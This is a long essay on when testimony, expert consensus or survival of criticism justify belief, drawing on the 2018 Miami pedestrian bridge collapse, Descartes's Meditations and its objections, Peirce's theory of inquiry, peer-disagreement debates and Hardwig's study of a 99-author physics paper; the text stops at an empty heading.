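# Why Believe a Claim: A Speaker's Word, a Community's Agreement, or Survival of Criticism

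## What can justify believing a claim

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and people's reasons for their beliefs. For most of its modern history, philosophers pictured one person thinking alone. René Descartes wanted inquirers to rely on their own reasoning. John Locke refused to count "other men's opinions floating in one's brain" as knowledge, and the Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, adopted a Latin motto that means roughly "take no one's word for it". Social epistemologists start instead from the fact that people depend on each other for much of what they believe, and ask when that dependence is reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, their field became established only in the last few decades.

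A pedestrian who asks why she should believe that a footbridge is safe might hear that the engineer says so, that all the engineers agree, or that other people tried to show it was unsafe and failed. These are three different grounds for belief: a speaker's word, a community's agreement, and survival of criticism. People usually offer them together, and for most bridges, distinguishing them makes no practical difference.

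### Truth, a person's reasons and a community's reasons

Justification is what makes it reasonable to believe a claim, and it doesn't depend on whether the claim turns out to be true. Suppose a man believes a footbridge will hold because his horoscope said he would be lucky that day. If the bridge holds, his belief was true, but he had no good reason for it. Now suppose a woman believes a bridge will hold because competent engineers certified it, but it has a flaw that no inspection at the time could have found. Her belief is reasonable even though it is false.

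People often run three questions together here. One is what makes the claim true. For the bridge the answer lies in concrete, steel and load, and would be the same if nobody had an opinion. (Some sociologists of science resisted this separation. Harry Collins, David Bloor and others in what became known as the "Strong Program" argued that scientists construct facts and do not discover them, on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account.)

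What justifies a particular person in believing the claim depends on the evidence that person has. The bridge's designer has her calculations, and the pedestrian has a certificate, or perhaps only the sight of other people crossing. One of them can be justified while the other is not, even though they believe the same claim.

We can also ask what justifies a community in accepting the claim, as when a highway authority decides to open the road or a profession decides what to teach. Adding up the members' judgments can give an incoherent result. In a standard example from legal theory, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, and the law makes him liable exactly when he had a duty not to do something and did it anyway. Judge 1 finds both the duty and the act, and so finds him liable. Judge 2 finds only the duty and Judge 3 finds only the act, so both find him not liable. By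 two votes to one on each question, the court holds that he had the duty, that he did the act, and that he is not liable. Under the law these three holdings are inconsistent, even though each judge's own findings are consistent.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a group's belief justified. Frederick Schmitt required every member to hold the belief with justification, which critics find so strict that hardly any group would qualify. Alvin Goldman looked at the process that turns members' beliefs into the group's belief, such as a majority vote, and asked whether it reliably yields truths when the members' beliefs are themselves justified. Jennifer Lackey asks what would happen if the members disclosed all their relevant evidence to each other and deliberated rationally about it. On her account, if this would reveal evidence that left the claim no longer probable enough, the group is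 not justified now, even if nobody has disclosed that evidence.

### A speaker's word

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses "testimony" for any statement by which one person tells another that something is so, in or out of court. A stranger who says that the petrol station is round the next corner is giving testimony.

Assurance is a speaker's taking responsibility for the truth of what they tell someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) retells an example from Kant. If I pack a suitcase in front of you with no plan to travel, I give you misleading evidence that I am leaving, but I don't invite you to believe anything. If I tell you "I am leaving town", I invite you to believe me and make myself answerable for the truth of what I said. Some philosophers base a whole theory of testimony on this act.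 Engineers give assurance formally when they sign a certificate. Under the 2025 edition of Standards for Highways' *CG 300*, a British procedure for approving road structures, both the team leader and a principal of the firm had to sign, and the designer and checker remained responsible after the authority accepted the certificate. A newer edition has since replaced it.

David Hume thought that a hearer needs reasons to trust a speaker before believing them, and that we rightly believe testimony only because we have observed that witnesses' reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid objected that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, yet it is strongest in childhood and experience then reduces it. He concluded that trust is a natural faculty, as fit to rely on as eyesight until something gives cause for doubt. The dispute is still open. Elizabeth Fricker calls the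 Reidian position a recipe for gullibility. C. A. J. Coady argues that hearers seldom have the evidence Hume's position requires, so anyone who insisted on it would end up believing almost nothing.

The two camps disagree less about the cases that matter most here. Both accept that a hearer should hesitate when there is a particular reason for doubt, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a controversial or self-serving assertion gives the hearer one. A stranger has nothing to gain by misdirecting a driver, but the pedestrian knows that a designer who vouches for her own bridge has something to gain.

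### Why nobody checks everything

Most people know how babies are born, how the blood circulates and where the continents lie because somebody told them. These examples from Coady show how little people would know if they followed the Royal Society's motto and accepted only what they had seen for themselves.

Checking a claim yourself can take more money and time than you have. In July 2016 the engineering firm Louis Berger offered to check the design of a pedestrian bridge in Miami for $110,000 over ten weeks, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A pedestrian deciding whether to use a bridge has about a minute, and she also lacks the training to follow the calculations.

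Checking a claim changes what an expert has to take on trust, but she still relies on other people's word. An engineer who recalculates a bridge uses published strengths for steel and concrete, load factors that a standards committee chose, and software written by strangers. She could test some of this herself, but not all of it, and not before the bridge opens.

### Agreement, and why it matters where it came from

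Consensus is agreement on a claim among nearly all members of a relevant community. For example, structural engineers agree that plain concrete is only about a tenth as strong when pulled as when crushed, which is why they put steel in it. The community has to be relevant because nobody should rely on a show of hands among commuters about the strength of concrete.

The classic argument for trusting agreement is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* above one half. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. For three people, this probability is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), where the first term covers all three being right and the second covers exactly two. If *p* is 0.6, this comes to about 0.65. With eleven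 people it is about 0.75, and with 101 about 0.98.

Both assumptions can fail. If everyone learned the same mistaken method, *p* can fall below one half, and then a bigger majority is more likely to be wrong. And if 100 of the 101 copy the remaining one, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, just as he is.

Independence therefore matters. Judgments are independent when no shared source, error or pressure produced them, and a checker is independent when they do not depend on the party they are checking. Two engineers who run the same faulty program have not made independent judgments, even if they have little to do with each other. Independence can also disappear without anyone behaving foolishly, as in the information cascades that Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues described in 1992. For example, almost everyone in a group might have private information that Nissan stock is a better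 buy than GM. The first buyer happens to hold the minority information and buys GM. The next buyer sees this, gives it more weight than her own information, and buys GM as well. Later buyers see the earlier purchases and do the same. An observer would see many people favouring GM, although nearly all of them started with evidence for Nissan.

Bridge authorities have tried to make design checks independent through their rules. Under *CG 300*, another engineer, who could belong to the design team, checked the simplest structures. A separate team, possibly from the same firm, checked structures in the next category. Category 3 structures required checkers from a separate organisation, which the designer proposed and the approving authority had to accept. To keep the checker's judgments independent as well, the Standards for Highways rules required the checker to build analytical models independently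 of the designer's. The two sides could not exchange calculation sheets, but they could consult each other to make sure their results were comparable.

### Survival of criticism

Critical scrutiny is the examination of a claim's evidence, methods and assumptions by people who are free to reject it. For example, a colleague who reads through bridge calculations is scrutinising them only if she can send them back instead of signing them.

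Adversarial checking is scrutiny by people trying to show that the claim is wrong. Suppose residents who oppose the footbridge hire an engineer to find a load that would bring it down. Because his aim is to find a fault, he has a reason to keep looking after the work appears to be in order, when the helpful colleague might stop. He may also have a reason to exaggerate what he finds.

### How the grounds come apart in practice

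On 15 March 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge in Miami fell onto the road below, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* identifies calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, as the probable cause and an inadequate outside review as a contributing cause. The investigation also shows how much a speaker's word, a community's agreement, and survival of criticism were each worth as grounds for belief in the days before the collapse.

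The builder relied on the designer's word that the bridge was safe. Cracks had appeared at one joint in February and had grown much worse after workers set the span on its piers on 10 March. On 13 March the designer, FIGG, emailed the builder that it had evaluated the matter further and "confirmed that this is not a safety issue". The next day a subcontractor, asked by the builder to tighten steel rods near the cracks, objected that the designer should analyse the bridge before any more work. The builder answered that FIGG had already confirmed there was no safety issue, so the builder's assurance rested on FIGG's evidence alone.

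There was also apparent agreement among the parties. All five, including the state transportation department and the university that had commissioned the bridge, knew about the cracks and attended a meeting on the morning of the 15th. The inspection firm asked for an outside review of the repair before it went ahead. Nobody closed the road, and the span collapsed that afternoon while a crew was tightening the rods.

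State rules had required an independent firm to review the design, and FIGG, the designer, had hired Louis Berger to do it. After cheaper bids came in, Louis Berger cut its fee to $61,000 and its time to seven weeks for what was on paper the same work. It then certified the plans without checking the joints between the truss members and the deck, where the fault was. It also lacked the state's qualification for reviewing complex concrete bridges, though a state website had mistakenly listed it as qualified. So the design had survived criticism, but only from one firm, which was working for the designer and had not examined the faulty joints.

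One of FIGG's own computer models put the sideways force on the joint that failed at about 2,000 kips (a kip is a thousand pounds of force). The designers sized the joint from other models, which gave less than 1,000. The NTSB investigators could not find out why. On Lackey's account, this seems enough to deprive the project team, as a group, of justification for believing the bridge safe, since full disclosure would have revealed the higher figure. It is much harder to argue that a member of the public who trusted the certificate was also unjustified.

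After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the bridge with a different software package. Their figures for the same joint were close, from 1,806 to 1,846 kips, but only partly independent, because all four worked for one agency. FIGG rejected the finding against its design and hired an engineering firm, which blamed the builder for not preparing a construction joint to the state's specifications, the trade publication Construction Dive reported. The investigators had considered the unroughened concrete at that joint and concluded that the joint would have been too weak even if the concrete had been properly roughened. A reader who can't redo the calculations has to decide whether to trust a public agency or a firm working for an interested party.

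The subcontractor who wanted an analysis first was right, though the firms above it disagreed. This doesn't justify believing lone dissenters in general, because many people who stand alone against a profession are mistaken, and outsiders can't always tell which ones are right. Claims also don't always attract critics. Scientists, for example, earn more credit for new findings than for repeating old ones, so a published result may stand for years because nobody tried to refute it.

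The cases that follow test these grounds in different ways. Descartes invited objections to his *Meditations*, and C. S. Peirce later argued that a community of inquirers, rather than a lone thinker, should judge conclusions. Their dispute tests whether one person can certify their own conclusions. A physics paper that drew on more expertise than any one author had tests what a speaker's word can cover. Comparing global warming with N-rays, a radiation that many physicists reported but that does not exist, tests when agreement is evidence. Psychology's replication projects test the critics' own standards, and joint studies by opponents, on consciousness and on AI risk, test whether rivals can settle anything together. Experiments with AI advisers test whether hearing two opposed sides helps someone who can't check either. The last cases are the AI company Anthropic's claims about its automated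 research, the reviews by the outside evaluator METR, and the terms on which such companies admit outsiders. They test how far a checker can stay independent of the company that lets it in.

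## Descartes's Meditations, the objections he invited, and Peirce's reply

In 1641 the French mathematician and scientist René Descartes published *Meditations on First Philosophy*, a short Latin book in which he claimed to prove that God exists and that the human mind is distinct from the body. Nobody can test either claim with an instrument, so readers have only his arguments to go on. He advised people not to read the book unless they were willing to think the arguments through with him. He believed that anyone who did so would become certain, without needing a teacher's word or the agreement of other philosophers.

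Descartes was certain of his two claims, but he still sent the manuscript to critics and asked the theologians of Paris to endorse it. We can therefore compare what his certainty, the published criticism and the request for official approval were each worth as reasons to believe the claims.

### Descartes's test of certainty

Descartes begins by noticing how many false things he has believed. He wants lasting foundations for the sciences. Checking his beliefs one at a time would never end, so he looks for reasons to doubt the principles they all rest on. He will treat anything that isn't completely certain as if it were false.

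Descartes first doubts his senses, because they have deceived him about small and distant things. That hardly seems enough to make him doubt that he is sitting by the fire in his dressing gown, but he has dreamt exactly this while lying undressed in bed, and he can find no reliable way to tell waking from sleeping. Dreaming gives him no reason to doubt arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. But an all-powerful God could have made him go wrong every time he adds two and three, and if there is no God and he is a product of chance, he has even less reason to think that his mind works well. To keep his old opinions from returning, he pretends that a malicious demon is doing everything it can to deceive him.

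Even the demon can't deceive Descartes about his own existence. If something is deceiving him, he must exist, so "I am, I exist" is true whenever he thinks it. (The better-known "I think, therefore I am" comes from his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637.) At this point he knows only that he is a thing that thinks, and he knows this only while he is thinking. He doesn't yet know that he has a body.

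Descartes then asks what made this one belief certain, and answers that he perceives it clearly and distinctly. His *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) calls a perception clear when it is present and open to an attentive mind, and distinct when it also contains nothing unclear. Someone with a bad toothache feels the pain clearly, but not distinctly if he confuses it with a guess about what is wrong with the tooth. Michael Moriarty (2008), in his introduction to *Meditations on First Philosophy*, describes how Descartes generalised from the single case of "I think" to the rule that whatever we conceive clearly and distinctly is true.

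This rule is the individual's test of truth, because each person must apply it to their own perceptions. But the possibility of a deceiving God threatens the rule, because such a God could make Descartes wrong even about two and three making five, which had seemed as clear as anything could. Descartes therefore argues that he has an idea of a perfect being, that an imperfect creature like himself could not have produced it, and that a perfect being must exist and have caused it. Since a perfect being would not deceive him, he concludes that his clear and distinct perceptions are true, and that he made his past mistakes by believing things he hadn't perceived in that way.

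Many of his contemporaries found the standard puzzling and, according to Moriarty, would have settled for probabilities where certainty wasn't available. Descartes himself granted that his old opinions were highly probable and more reasonable to believe than to deny. He was happy to live by them but refused to build science on them.

### Critics, and a request for approval

Descartes discusses no other thinker's views in the body of the *Meditations*, whereas an author trained in the medieval universities would have set out the arguments on both sides of each question and quoted the authorities before giving his own answer. Descartes had his friend Marin Mersenne, a friar who corresponded with scholars across Europe, collect objections from competent readers, and he printed them after the text with his replies. The 1641 edition had six sets of objections, with contributors including Mersenne,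 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher Pierre Gassendi and the theologian Antoine Arnauld. The 1642 edition added a seventh set, from the Jesuit Bourdin. Descartes asked readers not to judge the book until they had read all the objections and replies.

These critics were free to reject his arguments, and several did, so the scrutiny was real, but it had limits. Descartes and a friend had picked most of the critics, and Descartes wrote last. In the preface he declined to answer two longer attacks because they drew on arguments common among atheists. Moriarty reports that he hoped the objections would convince readers that the text had been rigorously examined, and that the replies would convince them it was invulnerable. Gassendi responded to the replies by publishing his objections again with criticisms of them. One claim did become narrower between the editions. The title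 of 1641 promised a proof that the soul is immortal, and the title of 1642 promised only that the soul is distinct from the body, which is what the book argues.

In his letter to the Sorbonne, the theology faculty in Paris, Descartes asks the theologians to correct his mistakes, fill in what is missing, and then endorse the proofs publicly. If they do, he predicts, other scholars will accept their judgment, and atheists will stop arguing for fear of seeming not to understand the proofs. Earlier in the letter, he complains that unskilled readers of geometry approve false proofs to look as if they understand them. He was counting on the same motive, and agreement of that kind would not have shown whether the proofs were sound.

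The first edition claimed the Sorbonne's approval. Moriarty reports one historian's account that the faculty appointed censors to read the book in the usual way, and that any text the censors did not condemn counted as approved. If so, the approval meant only that the censors had found nothing to condemn, not that the faculty endorsed the two proofs.

### Arnauld's circle

Descartes thought Arnauld the most penetrating of his readers. In his best-known objection, which *The Cartesian Circle* reprints with the related passages, Arnauld objected that Descartes's reasoning was circular. Descartes claims that God's existence guarantees the truth of clear and distinct perceptions, but his proof of God's existence relies on them. We would therefore have to trust such perceptions before proving the one thing that makes them trustworthy.

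In his letter to the Sorbonne, Descartes points out that Christians believe that God exists because Scripture teaches it, and believe Scripture because it comes from God. Unbelievers, he says, would call this circular.

Descartes answered Arnauld by distinguishing a proof that someone is following now from one they remember following. While he works through the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, he can't help believing it. Later he may remember only that he once found it clear, and he can wonder whether his mind goes wrong even about things that seem evident. Knowing that God exists removes this later doubt. So he can prove God's existence by relying on what is clear to him at the time, and afterwards rely on God for what he remembers. He accepted the odd consequence that an atheist can follow the triangle proof and still lack true knowledge of the theorem, because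 somebody could always make the atheist doubt it.

This gets him out of the circle only if present clarity needs no guarantee. But a person may be unable to doubt something while attending to it and still be wrong, which is exactly the worry the deceiving God was supposed to raise. Memory is also a problem, because once Descartes stops attending to the proof that God exists, he only remembers that proof too. He can go through it again whenever someone challenges him, but that again convinces him only while he attends to it. Philosophers still disagree about whether his answer succeeds on a better reading.

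Because Arnauld identified this step, anyone can now examine it without sharing Descartes's state of mind. Descartes was certain both before and after Arnauld wrote, so his certainty can't have been a sign that the step was safe. Descartes also had to say which beliefs need God's guarantee. He thought he had already explained this, but two sets of objectors had read him differently. Still, the exchange doesn't simply show that the argument failed, since Arnauld later became a follower of Descartes's philosophy and presumably did not think his own objection fatal.

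### Peirce against the solitary judge

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American scientist who spent years measuring gravity with pendulums, founded the philosophical movement called pragmatism. In his 1868 paper *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, he attacked Descartes's whole method.

Peirce thought Descartes's universal doubt was a pretence. Nobody can throw out all their beliefs by deciding to, and a person who goes through the motions will not be satisfied until they have recovered every one. He compared this to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. In his view, a person who really doubts something has a positive reason to, such as a surprising observation.

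Descartes could have replied that he never hid the pretence, since he says that he will pretend for a while and calls the doubt about a deceiving God very slight. But Peirce also says that people can't set aside a prejudice when it doesn't occur to them to question it, and the objections of 1641 give a good example. The proof of God needs the principle that an idea must have a cause with at least as much perfection as the idea represents. Descartes had put the sky, the earth and arithmetic in doubt but still relied on this principle. Caterus, a Dutch theologian, questioned it. In *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies* he argues that when somebody thinks of a thing, "being thought of" is only a label on the thing and needs no cause. Descartes answered that if a man has the idea of a very intricate machine, it makes sense to ask where he got the intricacy. Perhaps he saw such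 a machine, studied mechanics, or was clever enough to invent one. The answer is reasonable, but Descartes gave it because another person had read the manuscript and raised a question that his own doubt had missed.

Peirce's second complaint is that Descartes makes each person the absolute judge of truth. He says Descartes's test amounts to "Whatever I am clearly convinced of, is true," but someone who is really convinced has stopped reasoning and has no use for a test. Peirce saw the result among metaphysicians, who agreed only that their subject was more certain than physics. In the sciences, he says, a new theory is on probation until people agree on it. If "disciplined and candid minds" examine a theory carefully and reject it, its author should begin to doubt it too.

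Peirce also objects to resting everything on a single line of argument. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, so he wanted philosophers to reason with something more like a cable, whose fibres can each be slender if there are enough of them and they are closely connected. For example, if an argument has ten steps, each independently 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 percent. By contrast, if five independent arguments for the same conclusion each have an even chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 31 in 32. But if the five share a bad assumption, they are not independent and will all fail.

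### Four ways of settling opinion

Nine years later, Peirce asked how people settle on any belief. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), reprinted in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), he treats belief as a habit and doubt as an irritation that people struggle to escape. He calls this struggle inquiry, and it ends when opinion is settled. He therefore compares four methods of settling opinion by asking whether the opinions they produce will stay settled.

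A person can hold on to what they already think and avoid anything that might disturb it. Peirce calls this tenacity. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce admits that tenacity can make people happy, and he declines to call it irrational, since the tenacious man never set out to be rational. But tenacity fails when the man meets people who think differently and, in some saner moment, it occurs to him that their opinions may be as good as his own.

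The method of authority avoids this problem by fixing everyone's opinion at once. A state or church teaches the correct doctrine and silences anyone who rejects it, by massacre if necessary. Peirce ranks this method far above tenacity and grants that some organised faiths have lasted for very long periods. But no institution can control opinion on every subject. A few people will always notice that people in other countries and other centuries believed something else, and that they hold their own views only because of where and when they grew up.

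People can also talk freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. The astronomer Johannes Kepler at first preferred to space them by the regular solids. This method doesn't require anyone who likes one scheme to give it up for the other, so opinions shift as tastes do. Descartes's test seems to belong here, because someone who calls a proposition clear and distinct is reporting how it strikes them.

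The remaining method, science, settles belief by something that human thinking can't affect. It assumes that there are real things whose nature doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, and that they act on our senses in regular ways, so that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about them will reach the same conclusion. It is also the only one of the four methods that a person can follow wrongly. A scientist can reason badly by the standards of science and discover the mistake, but a tenacious man has no standard to meet beyond doing whatever he thinks is needed to keep his belief.

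De Waal (2006), in *Science Beyond the Self*, explains why Peirce thought only the scientific method was stable. Other people's opinions unsettle a belief held in any of the first three ways, so the believer has to shut them out. A scientist wants to hear them, because discussion removes the errors that come from one person's limited position. Peirce gives the example of two witnesses to a murder, one blind and one deaf. The blind man hears a shot and the deaf man sees someone fall. Their sensations have nothing in common, but they will agree on what happened if they talk for long enough.

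But the argument from stability is weaker than it looks. Peirce says that every creed has changed over time, but too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime, so each believer's opinion stays settled. If settled opinion were all that mattered, a sufficiently thorough tyranny would do. Near the end of the essay he makes a better argument, that people want their opinions to agree with the facts and only the fourth method gives them any reason to expect this. But this will persuade only someone who already cares about the facts.

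Peirce also concedes that science can't prove there are real things, since it assumes them. He replies that practising science has never made him doubt it, and that nobody really doubts it anyway. This sounds like Descartes, who also stopped at something he could not doubt. But Descartes consulted his own doubts, while Peirce invited anyone with a living doubt to consider the matter.

### What inquirers would agree on, and what to believe now

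In a companion essay, "How to Make Our Ideas Clear", Peirce defines truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Universal agreement alone does not make a claim true, though people sometimes read him that way. Human perversity, he says, might cause the whole species to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species lasts, and that proposition would still not be the one that sufficient investigation leads to. He repeats the point in a 1902 manuscript, *MS 599*, where he treats every assertion as an assurance by the speaker. Whether the asserted proposition is true still depends on how things are, not on what "any generation of men" may think.

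So this is an account of truth, and it gives little direct help to a person who has to decide today, because nobody can consult the final opinion. Peirce's 1868 remark is more useful here. He said that an author should begin to doubt a theory when competent and candid people examine it and refuse to accept it. That claim is about justification, and a person could accept it while rejecting everything Peirce says about truth.

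Peirce's account of truth has trouble with facts that have left no trace. In 1629 Descartes was working on a "little treatise" on metaphysics, which has since been lost or destroyed. If no copy, note or memory of its first sentence survives, no investigation will lead people to agree on what it was, yet there is surely a truth about what he wrote. Peirce anticipated this problem and answered that we can't say of any meaningful question that inquiry would never settle it. He pointed out that people had recently discovered what the stars are made of, which had once looked impossible, and that a stone at the bottom of the ocean may be fished up tomorrow. But astronomers had starlight to examine, and a stone can be recovered in a way that a burnt page can't. Someone defending Peirce could say that inquirers would have agreed if they had looked in time. This is plausible, but what they would have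 agreed on depends on what Descartes wrote, so the agreement no longer seems to explain the truth.

Peirce's favourite evidence that inquirers will converge was the speed of light. One person works it out from the transits of Venus and the aberration of the stars, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others from Fizeau's or Foucault's experiments on earth. Their results differ at first but draw together as each improves his method. This is good evidence for convergence on the speed of light, but weaker evidence for convergence on questions where nobody can take a measurement, such as those of metaphysics, which was Peirce's own example.

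Hildebrand, in *Genuine Doubt and the Community in Peirce's Theory of Inquiry*, also worries that scientists may care more about their own advancement than about the common goal, and that their theories may affect which observations they notice. Peirce answered that an inquirer must be ready to "dump his whole cartload of beliefs" as soon as experience goes against them. Hildebrand suggests reading Peirce's faith in human cooperation as a hope, because it would need much more evidence as a claim about human nature.

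Hildebrand also finds that Peirce softened towards deliberate doubt. In later writings, Peirce allowed philosophers to deliberately examine a belief before anything had made them doubt it, in order to uncover real doubts. On this view, Descartes's exercise looks less useless. Hildebrand sees a danger that people who could create doubts at will might do so to protect a favourite theory, and that inquirers could then diverge.

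In 1868 Peirce wrote that once people actually agree, the question of certainty becomes idle because nobody is left who doubts. That describes how people behave, but by his own later standard they might all be wrong. He can consistently claim only that agreement is evidence to the extent that the facts caused it. Astronomers who agree after measuring light in different ways give an outsider a reason to believe them. Scholars who subscribed to the Sorbonne's verdict because the Sorbonne had given it would have added no evidence for it.

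### When the experts disagree

Descartes told the Sorbonne that, with its support, nobody would dare to doubt that God exists or that the soul is distinct from the body. Two surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, allow a rough check of that prediction. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014) analyses the answers 931 professional philosophers gave in 2009, and *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) covers a 2020 survey with 1,785 respondents.

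| Philosophers who accept or lean towards the view that | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 15% | 19% |
| God does not exist | 73% | 67% |
| the mind is physical | 56% | 52% |
| the mind is not physical | 27% | 32% |
| there is an external world and we can know about it | 82% | about 80% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, rejected the question or gave some other answer. The two surveys drew on different populations, so the changes don't show that anyone changed their mind. About half of the people Bourget and Chalmers approached in 2009 responded, and under a quarter did in 2020.

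Philosophers have nearly reached a consensus on the external world, though hardly any would credit it to Descartes's proofs. They have not reached one on the mind. The figures on God look more lopsided, but they depend on whom we count as the relevant community. Among the 47 respondents in 2009 who specialised in the philosophy of religion, 72 percent accepted or leaned towards theism. Perhaps outsiders should listen to them because they know the arguments best. Or perhaps people who already believe in God are more likely to take up the subject, in which case the figure reflects who enters the field more than the strength of the arguments. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

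A philosopher who believes the mind is physical may learn that equally able colleagues disagree. According to the equal weight view, she should give each of their opinions as much weight as her own. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives an everyday case. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. It would be strange for either to insist on his own figure just because it is his. Both should become much less confident and work it out again.

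In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga makes the rule more exact. He says that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you would have thought that beforehand, supposing the two of you came to disagree in these circumstances. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two people who disagree is right, so for two equally reliable judges that probability is one half, however sure each feels.

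If philosophers applied this strictly, they would have to give up most of their firm opinions. Elga thinks they needn't. People who disagree about one large philosophical question usually disagree about many connected ones, so neither has good reason to count the other as an equally good judge of the whole area. This seems too convenient, since each camp can use it to discount the other, and Peirce's tenacious man could use it to discount anyone who disagrees with him.

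Thomas Kelly gives the main reply in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), objecting that under the equal weight view the original evidence no longer matters. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a claim to a probability of 0.2. One correctly says 0.2, and the other mistakenly says 0.8. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5 and both count as equally reasonable, although only one assessed the evidence properly. Kelly holds that what is reasonable depends on all the evidence, including both the original evidence and the fact that the two disagree. So the person who reasoned well may be entitled to change their estimate less.

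But the person who made the mistake feels just as sure that she reasoned well. Defenders of the equal weight view consider this decisive. Kelly would say it shows only that it can be hard to tell whether one is being reasonable, and that a person can be reasonable even when it is hard to tell. He seems right, but this doesn't much help someone deciding how confident to be, because she can't follow the advice "move less if you were right" without already knowing whether she was right. The equal weight view also has a problem, because able philosophers disagree about it, so by its own rule its defenders should not be very confident of it.

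Descartes and Arnauld were better placed than the two friends at the restaurant were before they rechecked the bill. Arnauld had said which step he thought was wrong, so Descartes could examine that step, as any reader of the exchange can, instead of deciding how much weight to give a clever man's disagreement. When an objector gives reasons, a claim can be judged mainly on those reasons, and the bare fact of disagreement matters most to people who can't assess them. For a layperson wondering whether the mind is physical, a split of 52 to 32 is weak evidence, and suspending judgment seems reasonable.

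A philosopher in the minority can go on defending the view that the mind isn't physical, and looking for better arguments, while thinking it only somewhat more likely than not, or even less likely. This fits well with Peirce's remark that new theories are on probation, because somebody has to argue for a theory during its probation and needn't be certain of it.

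## A physics paper no single author could vouch for

Descartes and Arnauld could each go through every step of Descartes's argument, but in much of modern science no one person can go through every step behind a result. "Charm Photoproduction Cross Section at 20 GeV", a letter of three and a half pages published in a physics journal in 1983, has 99 authors. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) asked whether any of them knew that its result was true.

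The letter is about charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as they form. At the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, the team fired photons into a chamber of liquid hydrogen, photographed the tracks, and searched the photographs for particles that had decayed within a centimetre of where they formed. They used the number of these decays to calculate how readily photons produce charmed particles, which is the "cross section" in the title.

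### What the paper took

William Bugg, a physicist at the University of Tennessee and one of the authors, told Hardwig how the work was done. The experiment was part of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups analyzed the data, looking through millions of photographs and measuring 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that showed charm. The West Coast group had 40 physicists and technicians, who spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the project took about 280 person-years, or seven forty-year careers.

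Even with that much time, one person would have lacked the skills. The 99 authors had different specialities, but all were experimentalists, and none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the equipment. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. The few people who had worked most closely with the data wrote a draft, and the whole team met to argue about it. So the other authors examined the paper, but presumably each could judge only the parts they were trained to understand.

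There would also have been no point in one person redoing the work. Bugg expected another group to have a much better technique within three years, and he thought that within five the paper would no longer be of general interest. (Hardwig describes the experiment as measuring how long charmed particles last. The letter he reprints reports how often they appear, and refers to an earlier paper for their lifetimes. This makes no difference to his argument, and he acknowledges in a footnote how much he depended on Bugg.)

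### Who knows the result?

Hardwig describes the structure of such research using letters for the people involved. Applied loosely to the charm paper, his scheme might look like this. A has tested the cameras and knows they are sharp enough to show very short tracks. C has studied the photographs and knows that, if the cameras are that sharp, certain tracks are charm decays, but takes A's word about the cameras. B knows how many photons entered the chamber. D takes B's word for the photons and C's word for the decays, and calculates the result. E reads it in a journal. Nobody in this chain has all the evidence, and D, who states the result, made none of the measurements behind it.

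Hardwig argues that this leaves us with a dilemma. One option is that D and E know the result, in which case people can know things without having the evidence for them, and perhaps without fully understanding them. The other is that only the group knows it, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". We could avoid the dilemma by denying that collaborative research produces knowledge, but Hardwig finds this unattractive because much of science would then not count as knowledge. He thinks the group option may be easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence and understand it. He also suggests that this option may be part of what Peirce meant when he put the community of inquirers before the individual.

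Neither option is comfortable, but the choice matters less for justification than for knowledge. A physicist planning the next experiment has to decide whether to rely on the charm result, and she can't settle that just by saying that the group knows it. Hardwig argues that she may rely on it if she has good reason to believe that the authors have good reasons. If such reasons weren't enough, he points out, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture came to know more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

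Hardwig also makes a stranger claim, that the reader's reason for believing the result isn't evidence for it. He says the case for the result is no stronger after she learns that the authors have evidence. This is true of the case as a whole, since her learning about the measurements doesn't add new ones. But before she read the paper, she may have had no idea how often charmed particles appear, and now one answer is much more probable for her than the rest. If evidence is whatever makes a claim more probable for someone, the authors' word is evidence for her. Hardwig's point is better taken as a warning against double counting. If another expert produces contrary measurements, the authors' measurements weigh against the new ones, and her belief in the authors adds nothing.

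### Character and fraud

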